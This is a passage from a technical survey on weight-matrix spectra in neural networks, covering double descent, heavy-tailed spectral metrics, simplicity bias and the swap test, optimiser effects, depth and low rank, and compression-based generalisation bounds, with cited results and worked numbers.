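| Strong | d^(−γ) ≪ λ ≪ 1 | About (4/λ)^(1/γ) outliers, the rest zero | λ^(2−1/γ) |
| Strong | λ ≪ d^(−γ) | All d target eigenvalues, slightly reduced | λ²d |
| Weak | n ≪ d | A sliver of noise, the rest zero | 1 |
| Weak | d ≪ n ≪ n_c | K outliers and a negligible bulk | (d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)) |
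| Weak | n_c ≪ n ≪ d² | K outliers and a growing amount of noise | (n/d²)^(2/5) |
| Weak | n ≈ d²/4 | A large bulk of noise | Unbounded as λ → 0 |
| Weak | d² ≪ n ≪ d^(2γ+1) | A shrinking bulk, with outliers emerging from its edge | d²/n |
| Weak | n ≫ d^(2γ+1) | All d target eigenvalues, slightly perturbed | d²/n |

The crossover n_c is d^(1+4γ/(14γ−5)), which is about 21,500 examples for γ = 1 and d = 1000. With weak weight decay, more data lowers the error up to roughly that point, raises it until about 250,000 examples, and then lowers it again. This pattern is called double descent. The error peaks where the network can only just fit the training labels, so it has to fit their noise as well. The number of detectable target directions rises throughout, even while the error increases.

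Stronger weight decay avoids the peak. Setting λ/4 close to 2δ, or λ ≈ 4√(Δd/n), removes the bulk and keeps the outliers. Defilippis and colleagues found that the best λ gives an error of order (d/n)^(1−1/(2γ)) for d ≪ n ≪ d^(2γ+1). No estimator can improve on this rate, even given the distributions of the target and the noise.

### Three sources of error

The learned spectrum also shows where the error comes from. Defilippis and colleagues split ‖S − T‖_F², which is half the expected squared error, into three parts.

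Underfitting is the sum of the squared target eigenvalues that produce no outlier. Overfitting is, to leading order, the sum of the squared bulk eigenvalues that remain after the cutoff, because the corresponding directions contain only noise. Approximation error comes from the directions the network has learned imperfectly.

The approximation error follows from two facts about outliers. A target eigenvalue s* above δ produces the learned eigenvalue e = s* + δ²/s* − c, and the squared cosine between the learned and the true direction is 1 − (δ/s*)². The squared distance between the learned and true rank-one matrices is then

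(e − s*)² + 2eδ²/s*.

The first term is the error in the size of the eigenvalue, and the second comes from the error in its direction. (The published formula lacks the factor of 2 in the second term, which does not affect the rates.)

Raising the cutoff to 2δ eliminates overfitting without losing any detectable direction. Raising it further removes weak outliers and shrinks the strong ones too much, so underfitting and approximation error both grow.

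### More data calls for a higher rank

For γ = 1 and a cutoff at the edge of the noise, K is 1/δ. Underfitting then contributes about 1/K, approximation error about 3/K, and overfitting nothing. The expected squared error is therefore about 8/K, or 4√(Δd/n). Quadrupling the data doubles the number of learned directions and halves the error.

The table applies these formulas to d = 1000 and Δ = 1, and gives the error as a share of the target's variance, which is 3.29. It leaves out the effect of E on δ, which matters most in the first row.

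| Examples n | λ | Rank of W | Effective rank | Stable rank | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 20 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 12% |
| 400,000 | 0.2 | 40 | 10.4 | 2.9 | 6% |
| 1.6 million | 0.1 | 80 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 3% |
| 6.4 million | 0.05 | 160 | 26.6 | 4.2 | 1.5% |

The rank grows eightfold from the first row to the last, while the stable rank less than doubles. The last network needs more than a few directions, despite its stable rank of 4. Cutting it to its 20 leading directions would roughly double its error, from 1.5% to 3.2%.

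The best rank for this target therefore grows with n, like n^(1/(2γ)), and it grows more slowly when the target's eigenvalues fall off faster. Defilippis and colleagues find that, without label noise, about n/d directions can be learned whatever the value of γ, because each direction consists of d numbers. The network in the first row has the lowest rank and the highest error because it has too little data to separate the weaker directions from noise. Too much weight decay has a similar effect. When γ = 1 and λ is well above its best value, the rank falls like 1/λ and the error grows in proportion to λ.

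### What is proved

The equations behind these results come from a theorem by Erba and colleagues, which gives the exact training loss, test error and singular values of W when d tends to infinity with n/d² and λ held fixed. The proof replaces each matrix xxᵀ − I with a random symmetric matrix, which leaves the limit unchanged. It then uses an iterative algorithm that converges to the minimiser and has errors that are simple to track.

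Most rows of the error-rate table lie outside that setting, because n is much smaller or much larger than d². Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the same equations still hold there, and solve them with approximations that are not fully rigorous. As numerical evidence, they trained networks with d from 100 to 800, noise variance 0.5 and three strengths of weight decay. The test errors agreed closely with the predictions over the whole range of n. Histograms of the learned eigenvalues, mostly at d = 800, also matched the predicted bulk and outliers.

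Erba and colleagues ran plain gradient descent in 300 dimensions and found the test error their theorem predicts. They also analysed targets that are themselves quadratic networks with random weights and m* neurons, where m* is much smaller than d. Without label noise and with vanishing weight decay, the network learns nothing until n reaches m*d/2, and it recovers the target exactly from n = 3m*d. For d = 1000 and m* = 10, these thresholds are 5,000 and 30,000 examples, so the nuclear-norm penalty lets the network recover a low-rank target from far fewer examples than the roughly 500,000 free entries in S.

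The solution often has far fewer than d non-zero eigenvalues, so the theorem also covers networks with fewer than d neurons, as long as m exceeds the rank of the solution. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) similarly conclude that gradient flow with weight decay finds the global minimum down to a certain width below d, and that narrower networks end at a higher loss. Their argument relies on simplifying assumptions that they checked numerically but did not prove.

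Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, proved how training without weight decay or label noise picks up the directions of a similar power-law target. Its number of directions grows more slowly than d. Under gradient flow on the expected loss, direction i stays unlearned until a time proportional to i^γ, and the network then learns it abruptly. For γ > 1/2, adding up many such steps gives a smooth loss curve of order

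t^(−(2γ−1)/γ) + m^(−(2γ−1)),

where t is rescaled time and m is the number of neurons. The second term is what remains when m neurons have learned the m strongest directions. For γ = 1, the loss is of order 1/t + 1/m, so a rank limit that does no harm early in training eventually becomes the main source of error.

Ben Arous and colleagues also showed that online SGD, with the weight vectors kept perpendicular and of length one, needs on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Lazy training needs at least on the order of d² examples to learn a quadratic target. The theorem for γ > 1/2 keeps the width fixed as d grows, so it covers a limited number of directions.

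### Power-law tails and test performance

Defilippis and colleagues took the names of their phases from Martin and Mahoney's earlier work on deep networks. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) sorts the eigenvalue distributions of WᵀW into stages, from a random bulk through a bulk with outliers to a heavy tail, where the density of eigenvalues near x falls like x^(−α). Martin and Mahoney speculate that all well-optimised large networks have heavy tails. In *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020), Martin, Peng and Mahoney used the fitted α and related measures to predict the quality of pretrained networks without any data. Under the usual reading, a well-trained layer has α between 2 and 6, a lower value indicates overfitting, and a higher one undertraining.

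The quadratic network provides a possible explanation for the power-law tail. The target has about x^(−1/γ) eigenvalues above x, so their density falls as x^(−1−1/γ), which gives α = 1 + 1/γ. The learned matrix S reproduces this tail once the noise and the cutoff are smaller than the weakest target eigenvalues. That takes a lot of data, which also lowers test error, so power-law tails and low test error tend to occur together.

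However, the same model doesn't support a fixed range for α, because the exponent depends on the target. With γ = 2, a network that has learned the target perfectly has α = 1.5, a value usually taken as a sign of overfitting. If the target has ten equally strong directions, the spectrum has no power-law tail, however well the network learns the target.

The quadratic network is also unusual because its function determines S and therefore every singular value of W. In a ReLU network, different weights can compute the same function. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, note that multiplying the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network without biases by b and dividing the second by b leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling alone can set measures that depend on the size of the weights, such as the largest eigenvalue, to any desired value.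 It does not change α, so they tested α by resetting layers instead.

They trained 100 ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST. The average test accuracy was 96.8%, and the average α of every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights. Many networks stayed accurate, particularly for layers three to five, but α moved far outside the range from 2 to 6. When they instead replaced a layer's weights with new random ones, some networks lost most of their accuracy while α stayed near 5. A small share of untrained layers also had an α between 2 and 6. Mason-Williams and colleagues obtained similar results for large pretrained image and language models.

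These experiments show that α does not reliably measure the quality of a single layer. They do not contradict the theory of quadratic networks, where the only trained layer determines the whole function.

It is also unclear whether the tails are power laws. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested the dense layers of large pretrained networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, and accepted a power law for only one layer, the third dense layer of AlexNet. A power law with an exponential cutoff fitted some of the other layers better.

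How well a measure of the weights predicts test accuracy can depend on which networks are compared. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, split one of their own measures into the scale of the weights and the shape of the spectrum. The shape predicted test accuracy well among networks of the same depth trained with different settings, but it could fail when networks of different depths were pooled. The scale predicted well in the pooled comparison but could fail among networks of the same depth.

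In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) concede that the earlier measures lack a rigorous statistical justification. They derive a replacement, a free energy that uses only the final layer, from the probability of the training labels under a simplified model of training. If the strength of the penalty is chosen to minimise the free energy, it equals, up to a constant, half the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Lower values should mean a better network, and the measure tracked test accuracy across image models and two families of language models.

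Wilson and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, one degree of heaviness is best, so a heavier tail is not always better. The free energy also becomes infinite when the rank of the final layer is below both of its dimensions, because the geometric mean is then zero. By this measure, exact low rank in the final layer indicates a poor network.

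## Simplicity bias as dependence on few input directions

The singular values of W are only indirect evidence of which input properties a network uses. A more direct test is to change part of an input and see whether the prediction changes. Such experiments show that trained networks often rely on a few input directions and ignore others that predict the label almost as well. This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency to use only the simplest predictive features.

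### The swap test

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated the bias with a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR, in which each example joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In one class the digit is 0 and the photograph shows a car, and in the other the digit is 1 and the photograph shows a truck, so either half is enough to classify the example. According to the account of the experiment in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and ensembles did not help.

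With MNIST-CIFAR, the experimenter knows in advance which pixels hold which feature. Morwani and colleagues gave a definition that works without this knowledge. Let P be the matrix that projects an input onto some k-dimensional subspace, and let P⊥ = I − P. Any input x is then the sum of an inside part Px and an outside part P⊥x. A network f satisfies the definition if some P with k much smaller than d meets two conditions. For two random inputs x and x′, the network must give the mixed input

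Px + P⊥x′

the same label as x, except with a small probability ε_1. A new network trained only on the outside parts must also come within a small ε_2 of f's accuracy. Without the requirement on the new network, the definition would cover any network that has correctly learned a multi-index target and ignores useless directions.

The swap test mixes many random pairs of inputs and counts how often the label changes. Swapping the outside part should almost never change the label, while swapping the inside part should change it as often as two random inputs have different labels. If the classes are equally common, that is 50% of the time for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

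*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) objects that measures based on low-dimensional projections rely on carefully controlled datasets. This objection applies more to MNIST-CIFAR than to the swap test, which needs only a trained network, a projection and some inputs.

### Why a wide network uses one coordinate

Morwani and colleagues proved that very wide ReLU networks satisfy the definition exactly, with k = 1, for a family of classification problems. The labels are 1 and −1, and the input coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate separates the classes linearly, since it is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones, with γ ≥ 1. Every other coordinate can take the value 0 for negative examples and the values 1 and −1 for positive ones, so no threshold on it separates the classes. At least one of these other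 coordinates must still determine the label, for example by being close to 0 for negative examples and close to 1 or −1 for positive ones.

The network has biases, a factor 1/m in front of the sum and rich-regime initial weights. In the limit of infinite width, a 2020 theorem by Chizat and Bach says that gradient flow with the logistic loss ends at the network with the largest margin, provided it converges and meets some technical conditions. Morwani and colleagues showed that this network is unique and contains only two kinds of neuron. Up to a constant factor, its output is

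f(x) = max(0, γx_1 + 1) − max(0, 1 − γx_1).

W therefore has rank one, and swapping all the other coordinates leaves the output unchanged, however many of them there are.

The proof shows why the network does not rely on the other coordinates. The smallest margin cannot exceed any weighted average of the margins over the examples. The network's output is an average over neurons, so this weighted average cannot exceed what the best single neuron achieves. Morwani and colleagues put half the weight on a negative example with x_1 = −γ and zeros elsewhere, and spread the other half evenly over positive examples with x_1 = γ and every combination of 1 and −1 in the other coordinates.

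On these examples, a neuron of length one that uses only x_1 achieves an average margin of √(1 + γ²)/4, which is at least 0.35. A neuron that ignores x_1 achieves at most 0.125, because each positive example has a mirror image with the opposite signs in the other coordinates, and the neuron cannot respond strongly to both. If it spreads its weights evenly over many coordinates, it achieves only about 0.10. Using the other coordinates together with x_1 does not help either. Once a neuron is active on all the positive examples, its responses to the random signs average to zero, so weights on those coordinates take up part of its fixed length without increasing the average margin.

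Under the theorem's assumptions, the first coordinate separates the classes linearly and also has the widest gap. The two classes lie 2γ apart along it, which is at least 2, while the gap in any other coordinate is at most 1. The theorem does not cover the case where the linear feature is much weaker than the others.

Inputs can also lie close to the decision boundary even when the margin is large for a given weight norm. If each of the other coordinates is near 0 for one class and near ±1 for the other, the classes are about √(d − 1) apart in those coordinates combined. For d = 10,001 and γ = 1, this distance is about 100, compared with 2 along the coordinate that the network uses.

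Simplicity bias can also arise when the data are not linearly separable. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a version that makes no structural assumptions about the data, by linking the learned features to the extrema of a function similar to the one that governs early alignment. The proof does not identify the features explicitly.

### Tests on pretrained image features

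To test on real images, Morwani and colleagues used a fixed ResNet-50, a deep image network pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 2,048 features. They then trained two-layer networks with these features as the input x, using SGD with momentum. The networks had 100 ReLU neurons, or 8,000 for ImageNet. In the rich regime, the effective rank of W fell sharply during training, so P projects onto the top singular directions of W.

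Imagenette contains ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, and its binary version contains two of them. Waterbirds contains water birds and land birds, mostly shown against matching backgrounds. The last two columns give the accuracy of the original network and of a new network trained on the outside parts alone.

| Dataset | Rank of P | Labels changed by swapping the outside part | Labels changed by swapping the inside part | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the inside part |
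|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 6.4% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 12.0% | 89.9% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 6.8% | 36.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 5.4% | 45.2% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13.1% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

On ImageNet, swapping the inside part changed close to 99.9% of the labels, the theoretical maximum, even though the subspace covers only 7% of the dimensions. Swapping the outside part changed 13% of the labels, so it still had some influence. In the binary tasks, changes of 5–7% are larger than they look, because two random inputs have different labels at most half the time.

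The new network was nearly as accurate as the original in most cases, with a drop of 2.4 percentage points on ImageNet. The exception was Imagenette, where accuracy dropped by almost eight points, so the ten directions held information that the rest could not fully replace.

The network's width explains part of the result for the smaller datasets. With 100 neurons, W has rank at most 100, so at least 1,948 of the 2,048 input directions cannot affect the output, however the network is trained. The swap test adds to this by showing that the network needed only a few of the remaining 100. The ImageNet network had more neurons than inputs, so its width imposed no such limit.

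The directions are also in ResNet-50's feature space, not pixel space. ResNet-50 had already learned to separate the ImageNet classes, and it may have spread the relevant information over many features, which would make it easier for a new network to succeed without the original directions. For Waterbirds, the reported accuracy weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data, so birds on unusual backgrounds have little effect on it.

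### Few directions without a low-rank W

In the lazy regime, W keeps a high effective rank, so Morwani and colleagues could not identify a small subspace from its singular values. They instead kept the network fixed and searched for a projection P onto such a subspace. The search favoured projections for which the network predicted correctly from the part of the input inside the subspace and gave each class equal probability from the part outside it.

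On ImageNet, the search found a rank-200 projection that largely determined the network's predictions. Swapping the part of the input outside the projection's subspace changed 18% of the predicted labels, while swapping the part inside it changed 99.7%. A new network trained without the inside part reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for the original. On Imagenette, with a rank-15 projection, swapping the outside part changed 11% of the labels and swapping the inside part changed 90%. The new network reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the original. The result was weakest on Waterbirds, where swapping the part outside a rank-6 projection's subspace changed 21% of the labels.

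A short calculation shows how the output can depend on few directions when W does not have low rank. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix to the random initial weights, so that W = W_0 + c·avᵀ, where v is a unit vector and the output weights a have length one. If each neuron changes only slightly, the output is approximately

f_0(x) + c(v·x) · [the sum of a_j² over the neurons active on x],

where f_0 is the initial output. In a wide network, about half the neurons are active on any input, so the bracket is close to 1/2 and the change in the output is (c/2)(v·x). It depends on one direction. Once it outweighs f_0, so does the prediction.

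However, the added matrix has Frobenius norm c, whereas W_0, with the usual initial variance of 1/d, has a norm of about √m, or 89 for 8,000 neurons. The added matrix can therefore determine the predictions while barely changing the effective rank of W. W still responds to every input direction, but the responses from W_0 largely cancel in the output because the output weights have random signs.

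Morwani and colleagues also proved a version for the infinitely wide lazy network with the largest margin. In their dataset, x_1 = γy, and every other coordinate is 0 for negative examples and 1 or −1 for positive ones. When d is large enough and γ is between 7 and a small multiple of √d, the network's prediction in the swap test depends on x_1 alone. Replacing x_1 with any value of at least 0.73 makes the prediction positive, and replacing it with any value of at most −0.95γ makes the prediction negative.

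This dependence lets a relatively small change to the input flip the network's prediction. With γ = 7, changing x_1 by less than 14 turns a positive prediction into a negative one. In 10,000 dimensions, a classifier that used the other coordinates could require a change of about 50, if the theorem's unspecified constants allow these values.

The experiments do not isolate the effect of the initial weights on rank, because the rich networks were also trained with learning rates at least ten times larger than the lazy ones. Even so, a high-rank W does not rule out simplicity bias.

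### Training a second network on what the first ignored

The second condition in the definition suggests a remedy for simplicity bias. Morwani and colleagues' method, OrthoP, trains one network, removes from the inputs the directions that network used, trains a second network on what remains, and takes a weighted average of their outputs. For the data in the rich-regime theorem, the first network uses only the linear coordinate and the second uses only the other coordinates.

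Two networks trained independently on the same data made nearly the same mistakes. On ImageNet, the less accurate network in each pair also made 93% of the more accurate one's mistakes. OrthoP reduced this overlap to 88% on ImageNet, and from 96% to 79% on binary Imagenette. It also made the two networks' outputs less correlated within each class, but the correlation on ImageNet was still 0.93, so the second network is only partly independent of the first.

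The combined network withstood Gaussian noise better than an average of two independently trained networks, and about as well as an existing method for training diverse networks. A simple model explains the gain. Suppose each network's score contains a signal s and noise of standard deviation τ. If both networks use the same direction, they receive the same noise, and averaging leaves the ratio s/τ unchanged. If they use perpendicular directions, the noise is independent and averaging raises the ratio by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The experiments added noise to ResNet-50's features, so they do not show how the method performs on noisy images.

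### Accurate predictions that small changes can reverse

The preference for a large margin can produce good accuracy but poor robustness. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with biases and both layers trained. The inputs come from k normal clusters, each with its own label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, which excludes the opposite clusters on which leaky ReLU networks did no better than guessing.

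With at least k(ln d)² training examples, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions for the largest margin has a low test error, with high probability. This holds for any width, and the number of examples can exceed the input dimension, up to a limit that grows faster than any power of d. Any method needs at least one example from every cluster, so k(ln d)² is the smallest possible number of examples, up to logarithmic factors.

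The same networks are vulnerable to a single change. Let z be a suitable multiple of

y_1μ_1 + … + y_kμ_k,

where μ_j is the centre of cluster j and y_j its label. Subtracting yz from an input with label y reverses almost every prediction. If each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, z has length of order √(d/k), which is much shorter than the distance between clusters when k is large. The same z works for nearly all inputs and for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions.

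A robust network exists, with one neuron per cluster:

f(x) = the sum of y_j max(0, 4μ_j·x/d − 2).

Near a cluster centre, only that cluster's neuron is active, so the output depends on only one direction. A linear classifier with weights (y_1μ_1 + … + y_kμ_k)/d depends on all k directions, so the effects of small changes along them add up. Frei and colleagues showed that trained ReLU networks are vulnerable to such changes in the same way, although they are nonlinear.

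For example, a dataset might have 25 perpendicular cluster centres in 10,000 dimensions, each 141 from the others, with very little noise. At a centre, a change of length 20 reverses the linear classifier's prediction, while reversing the robust network's prediction takes a change of at least 50. This robustness requires W to have rank 25, because each cluster has its own direction.

The theorem assumes well-separated clusters. If the noise has variance one in every coordinate and the cluster centres are perpendicular, its conditions allow only 13 clusters, even in 100 million dimensions. The theorem also does not bound the rank of a trained W. It shows that changing the input along one direction is enough to reverse most predictions, but the network may still depend on the others.

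### How the optimiser changes the bias

Gradient descent takes its largest steps along the directions with the largest gradients, so an optimiser that rescales the gradient can learn different features. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on two-layer ReLU networks without biases. In its two-dimensional data, the negative class is one Gaussian cluster on the left and the positive class is two clusters on the right, one above the other, so the best boundary is bent.

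They proved that gradient flow turns every neuron towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so W approaches rank one and the boundary is a straight line. They then analysed Adam without momentum, which replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign. The vertical part of a neuron's gradient therefore affects the update as much as the horizontal part, even when it is small. As a result, neurons with positive output weights end up along (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the others along (−1, 0). With equal numbers of positive and negative output weights, the stable rank of W is 1.5 and the boundary bends.

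The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss that measures only the correlation between outputs and labels. In experiments with finite data and the logistic loss, Adam still learned a bent boundary, but it improved test accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points.

The gap was larger when a simple feature became misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues added a patch to each MNIST digit, with a colour that matched the digit's class, then reversed the colours at test time. A two-layer network trained with SGD reached 66.6% accuracy, and one trained with Adam reached 86%.

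In a version of MNIST-CIFAR, the digit matched the label in 95% of the training examples, and the photograph matched it in all of them. Deeper networks trained with SGD were 0.8% accurate on the worst combination of digit and photograph, and those trained with Adam were 14.2% accurate. Both relied mostly on the digit. When Vasudeva and colleagues refitted only the last layer on data with all combinations equally common, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 71.0% and 84.7%. The hidden layers therefore contained information about the photographs that the original last layers hardly used.

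Learning more features is not always better. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to one. In linear networks, a simplified version learns all directions at the same speed, whereas gradient descent learns the strong ones first. They trained convolutional networks on digits with one extra pixel, whose position indicated the label, and tested them on digits without it. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, because it learned the digit first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

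A second experiment used a linear network with seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four items. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the shared 64 × 64 matrix reached approximate rank 4, reflecting a structure that all the formats shared, and the network also handled the unseen combinations. With simplified Muon, the network fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest, and its matrix had a much higher effective rank.

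Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), however, report in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* that, across several image and language models, networks trained with Muon had hidden states of higher effective rank than those trained with Adam. They also coped better with corrupted inputs and transferred better to new tasks. Whether simplicity bias helps therefore depends on whether the strongest feature in the training data remains reliable when the inputs or task change.

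The amount of training data also affects which features a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of the model's description and the length of the labels' description given the model. In some cases, more data rules out a shortcut because a robust but complex feature then shortens the labels' description by more than it lengthens the model's. In others, limited data stops a network from learning complex cues that are unreliable.

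Small batches can also restore a preference for strong directions. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) derives that, under simplified Muon with the full batch, a singular value s of a two-layer linear network grows at rate √s as long as it is below its target value s*. Small batches add noise. When the noise is large, the sign of a number plus noise is, on average, roughly proportional to the number, so the growth rate becomes proportional to √s(s* − s).

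Under the full-batch rule, a singular value that starts near zero and has target 4 takes twice as long to reach half its final size as one with target 1. Under the noisy rule, it takes half as long as the one with target 1, though this separation is still weaker than under gradient flow. Jacobs and Burkholz assumed noise of equal strength in every direction, which real batches do not have. However, smaller batches also gave hidden representations of lower effective rank in their vision and language models.

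### Does depth strengthen the bias?

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that deeper networks favour simpler solutions because a larger share of their possible weights maps inputs to low-rank embeddings. An embedding here is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, so the conjecture is not directly about W.

Huh and colleagues sampled random networks with layers of 32 neurons and found that the effective rank of the embeddings fell with depth, for both linear and ReLU networks. The pattern persisted after training. In linear networks it also appeared with Adam, with an evolutionary method, and when they picked the best of 100,000 random networks. Gradient descent is therefore not the only source of the bias. They also proved that, for linear networks of infinite width with normal random weights, adding a layer never raises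 the effective rank of the product of the weight matrices.

They replaced single linear layers with products of several matrices to vary depth without changing which functions a network can compute. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, this raised a six-layer network's accuracy from 57.0% to 63.5% with four matrices per layer, but only to 61.5% with eight. On ImageNet, using two matrices per layer raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the eight-layer AlexNet and 0.4 points for an 18-layer network, but lowered it for networks with 34 or more layers. Very deep networks also failed to fit high-rank linear targets that shallow ones fitted perfectly.

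Low rank may not explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-100, penalising the effective rank directly improved accuracy by 0.2 points and penalising the stable rank improved it by 1.3, while using two matrices per layer improved it by 4.2. Huh and colleagues suggest that extra layers also change the path of gradient descent in ways that a penalty does not reproduce.

The effect on first-layer weights can differ from the effect on embeddings. When Morwani and colleagues trained deeper networks on ResNet-50's features, the effective rank of the weight matrices still fell during training, but it fell less in the early layers.

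## Compression and generalisation bounds

Storing an m × d matrix W of rank r as two factors takes r(m + d) numbers instead of md. With m = 1,000 neurons, d = 784 pixels in an MNIST digit and r = 10, that is 17,840 numbers instead of 784,000. Computing Wx through the factors reduces the number of multiplications by the same proportion. Factoring increases storage once r exceeds md/(m + d), which is about 439 here, so even a matrix with two thirds of the full rank of 784 would take more storage in factored form.

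Trained matrices rarely have exact low rank, so compression in practice means truncating W to its r largest singular values.

### When truncation changes the output

The bound ‖a‖ · s_{r+1} · ‖x‖ on the change in a ReLU network's output covers the worst case over all inputs of a given length. For uncorrelated inputs with mean zero and variance one, the average squared change is at most

‖a‖² · (s_{r+1}² + s_{r+2}² + …).

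The worst-case error therefore depends on the largest discarded singular value, while the average error depends on all the discarded values. A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the inputs vary more along it than along other directions.

A classifier keeps its prediction if the change is smaller than |f(x)|. The discarded part must therefore be small compared with the output, and being small compared with W is not enough. Consider the network

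f(x) = max(0, 10x_1 + x_2) − max(0, 10x_1 − x_2).

When x_1 is at least |x_2|/10, both neurons are active and the output is 2x_2. The singular values of W are 10√2 and √2, so its stable rank is 1.01 and the leading direction carries 99% of the squared norm. Truncating W to rank one gives both neurons the weight vector (10, 0), so the output is zero for every input. The first coordinate causes the largest responses in the neurons, but those responses cancel in the output. The average brightness of an image could behave like x_1 if it dominated W without carrying information about the class.

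A lemma by Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, seems at first to reward a low stable rank. If one keeps only the singular values that are at least δs_1, at most

(stable rank of W) / δ²

of them remain, because each contributes at least δ²s_1² to the squared Frobenius norm. But to keep the output within γ of its original value for all inputs of length up to B, the worst-case bound requires δ = γ/(‖a‖s_1B). The number of directions kept is then at most

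‖W‖_F² ‖a‖² B² / γ²,

and the stable rank has dropped out. For a fixed Frobenius norm, a lower stable rank means a larger s_1, which calls for a finer cutoff, and the two effects cancel.

### Truncating trained networks

*Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST to a test accuracy of 98%. Keeping only the 60 largest singular values of its first-layer matrix left the accuracy at 98%. The truncated matrix can be stored as two factors with about 107,000 numbers in total, or 14% of the original 784,000.

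However, the discarded directions sometimes carry useful information. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) tested a fully connected MNIST network by removing the singular values inside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, the range that a random matrix would produce. Test accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%, so the error rate more than tripled. The remaining singular values preserved most of the accuracy, but directions whose singular values looked random still contributed to the predictions.

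*HalfNet* (2026) gives a rougher comparison for a smaller network, with 64 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 97.14%. Nine directions held 60% of the spectral energy of its first-layer matrix, and 17 held 80%. A separate model restricted to 8 learned directions reached 94.34% accuracy, and one restricted to 16 reached 95.30%. These models draw their features at random from a learned distribution, so the smaller number of directions may not be the only reason for their lower accuracy.

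Two studies of other architectures show that the share of the norm kept by truncation poorly predicts the effect on accuracy. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) examined a recurrent network trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number). The network's hidden layer had 256 dimensions, but the network stayed 100% accurate with only 12 singular directions in three of its matrices and 32 in the fourth. These directions held between 85% and 96% of the sum of the singular values. With only the remaining directions, the network's accuracy was at chance.

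*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) found the opposite in another deeper model. Truncation to rank 50 kept about 88% of the squared Frobenius norm of the weight changes from training, but the model performed at chance. Accuracy began to recover only around rank 80 to 100. The experiment truncated all the main matrices at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer. This cannot happen when truncating only the first layer of a two-layer network.

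### From a small network to a bound on its error

Compression can also help bound the generalisation gap, because a network with few parameters has limited freedom to fit noise. Arora, Ge and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. For a network f that classifies by the sign of its single output, the argument has four steps.

1. Before seeing the data, choose a family of small networks with q adjustable numbers, each of which can take v values. The family has v^q members.
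2. For any single member, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its true error exceeds its training error by more than t. This probability is at most e^(−2nt²) for n independent examples.
3. Add up these probabilities over the whole family. With probability at least 1 − p, every member then has a true error of at most its training error plus

   √((q log v + log(1/p)) / (2n)).

4. Find a member g whose output stays within γ of f's output on every training input. It can misclassify only those training examples on which f has a margin of at most γ.

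The true error of g is therefore at most the share of training examples on which f has a margin of γ or less, plus the square-root term. The size of f does not appear in the bound. The data can be used to choose g from the family, as long as the family itself does not depend on the data.

The table gives the square root for 60,000 examples, 784 inputs and 1,000 neurons with biases, assuming that rounding every number to eight bits does no harm.

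| Rank of W | Numbers to store | Bound on true error minus training error |
|---|---|---|
| 784 (no compression) | 786,000 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 109,040 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 19,840 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 3,784 | 0.42 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information at rank 60, the rank that preserved the accuracy of the MNIST network above. At rank one, reducing the bound to 0.10 would take about a million examples.

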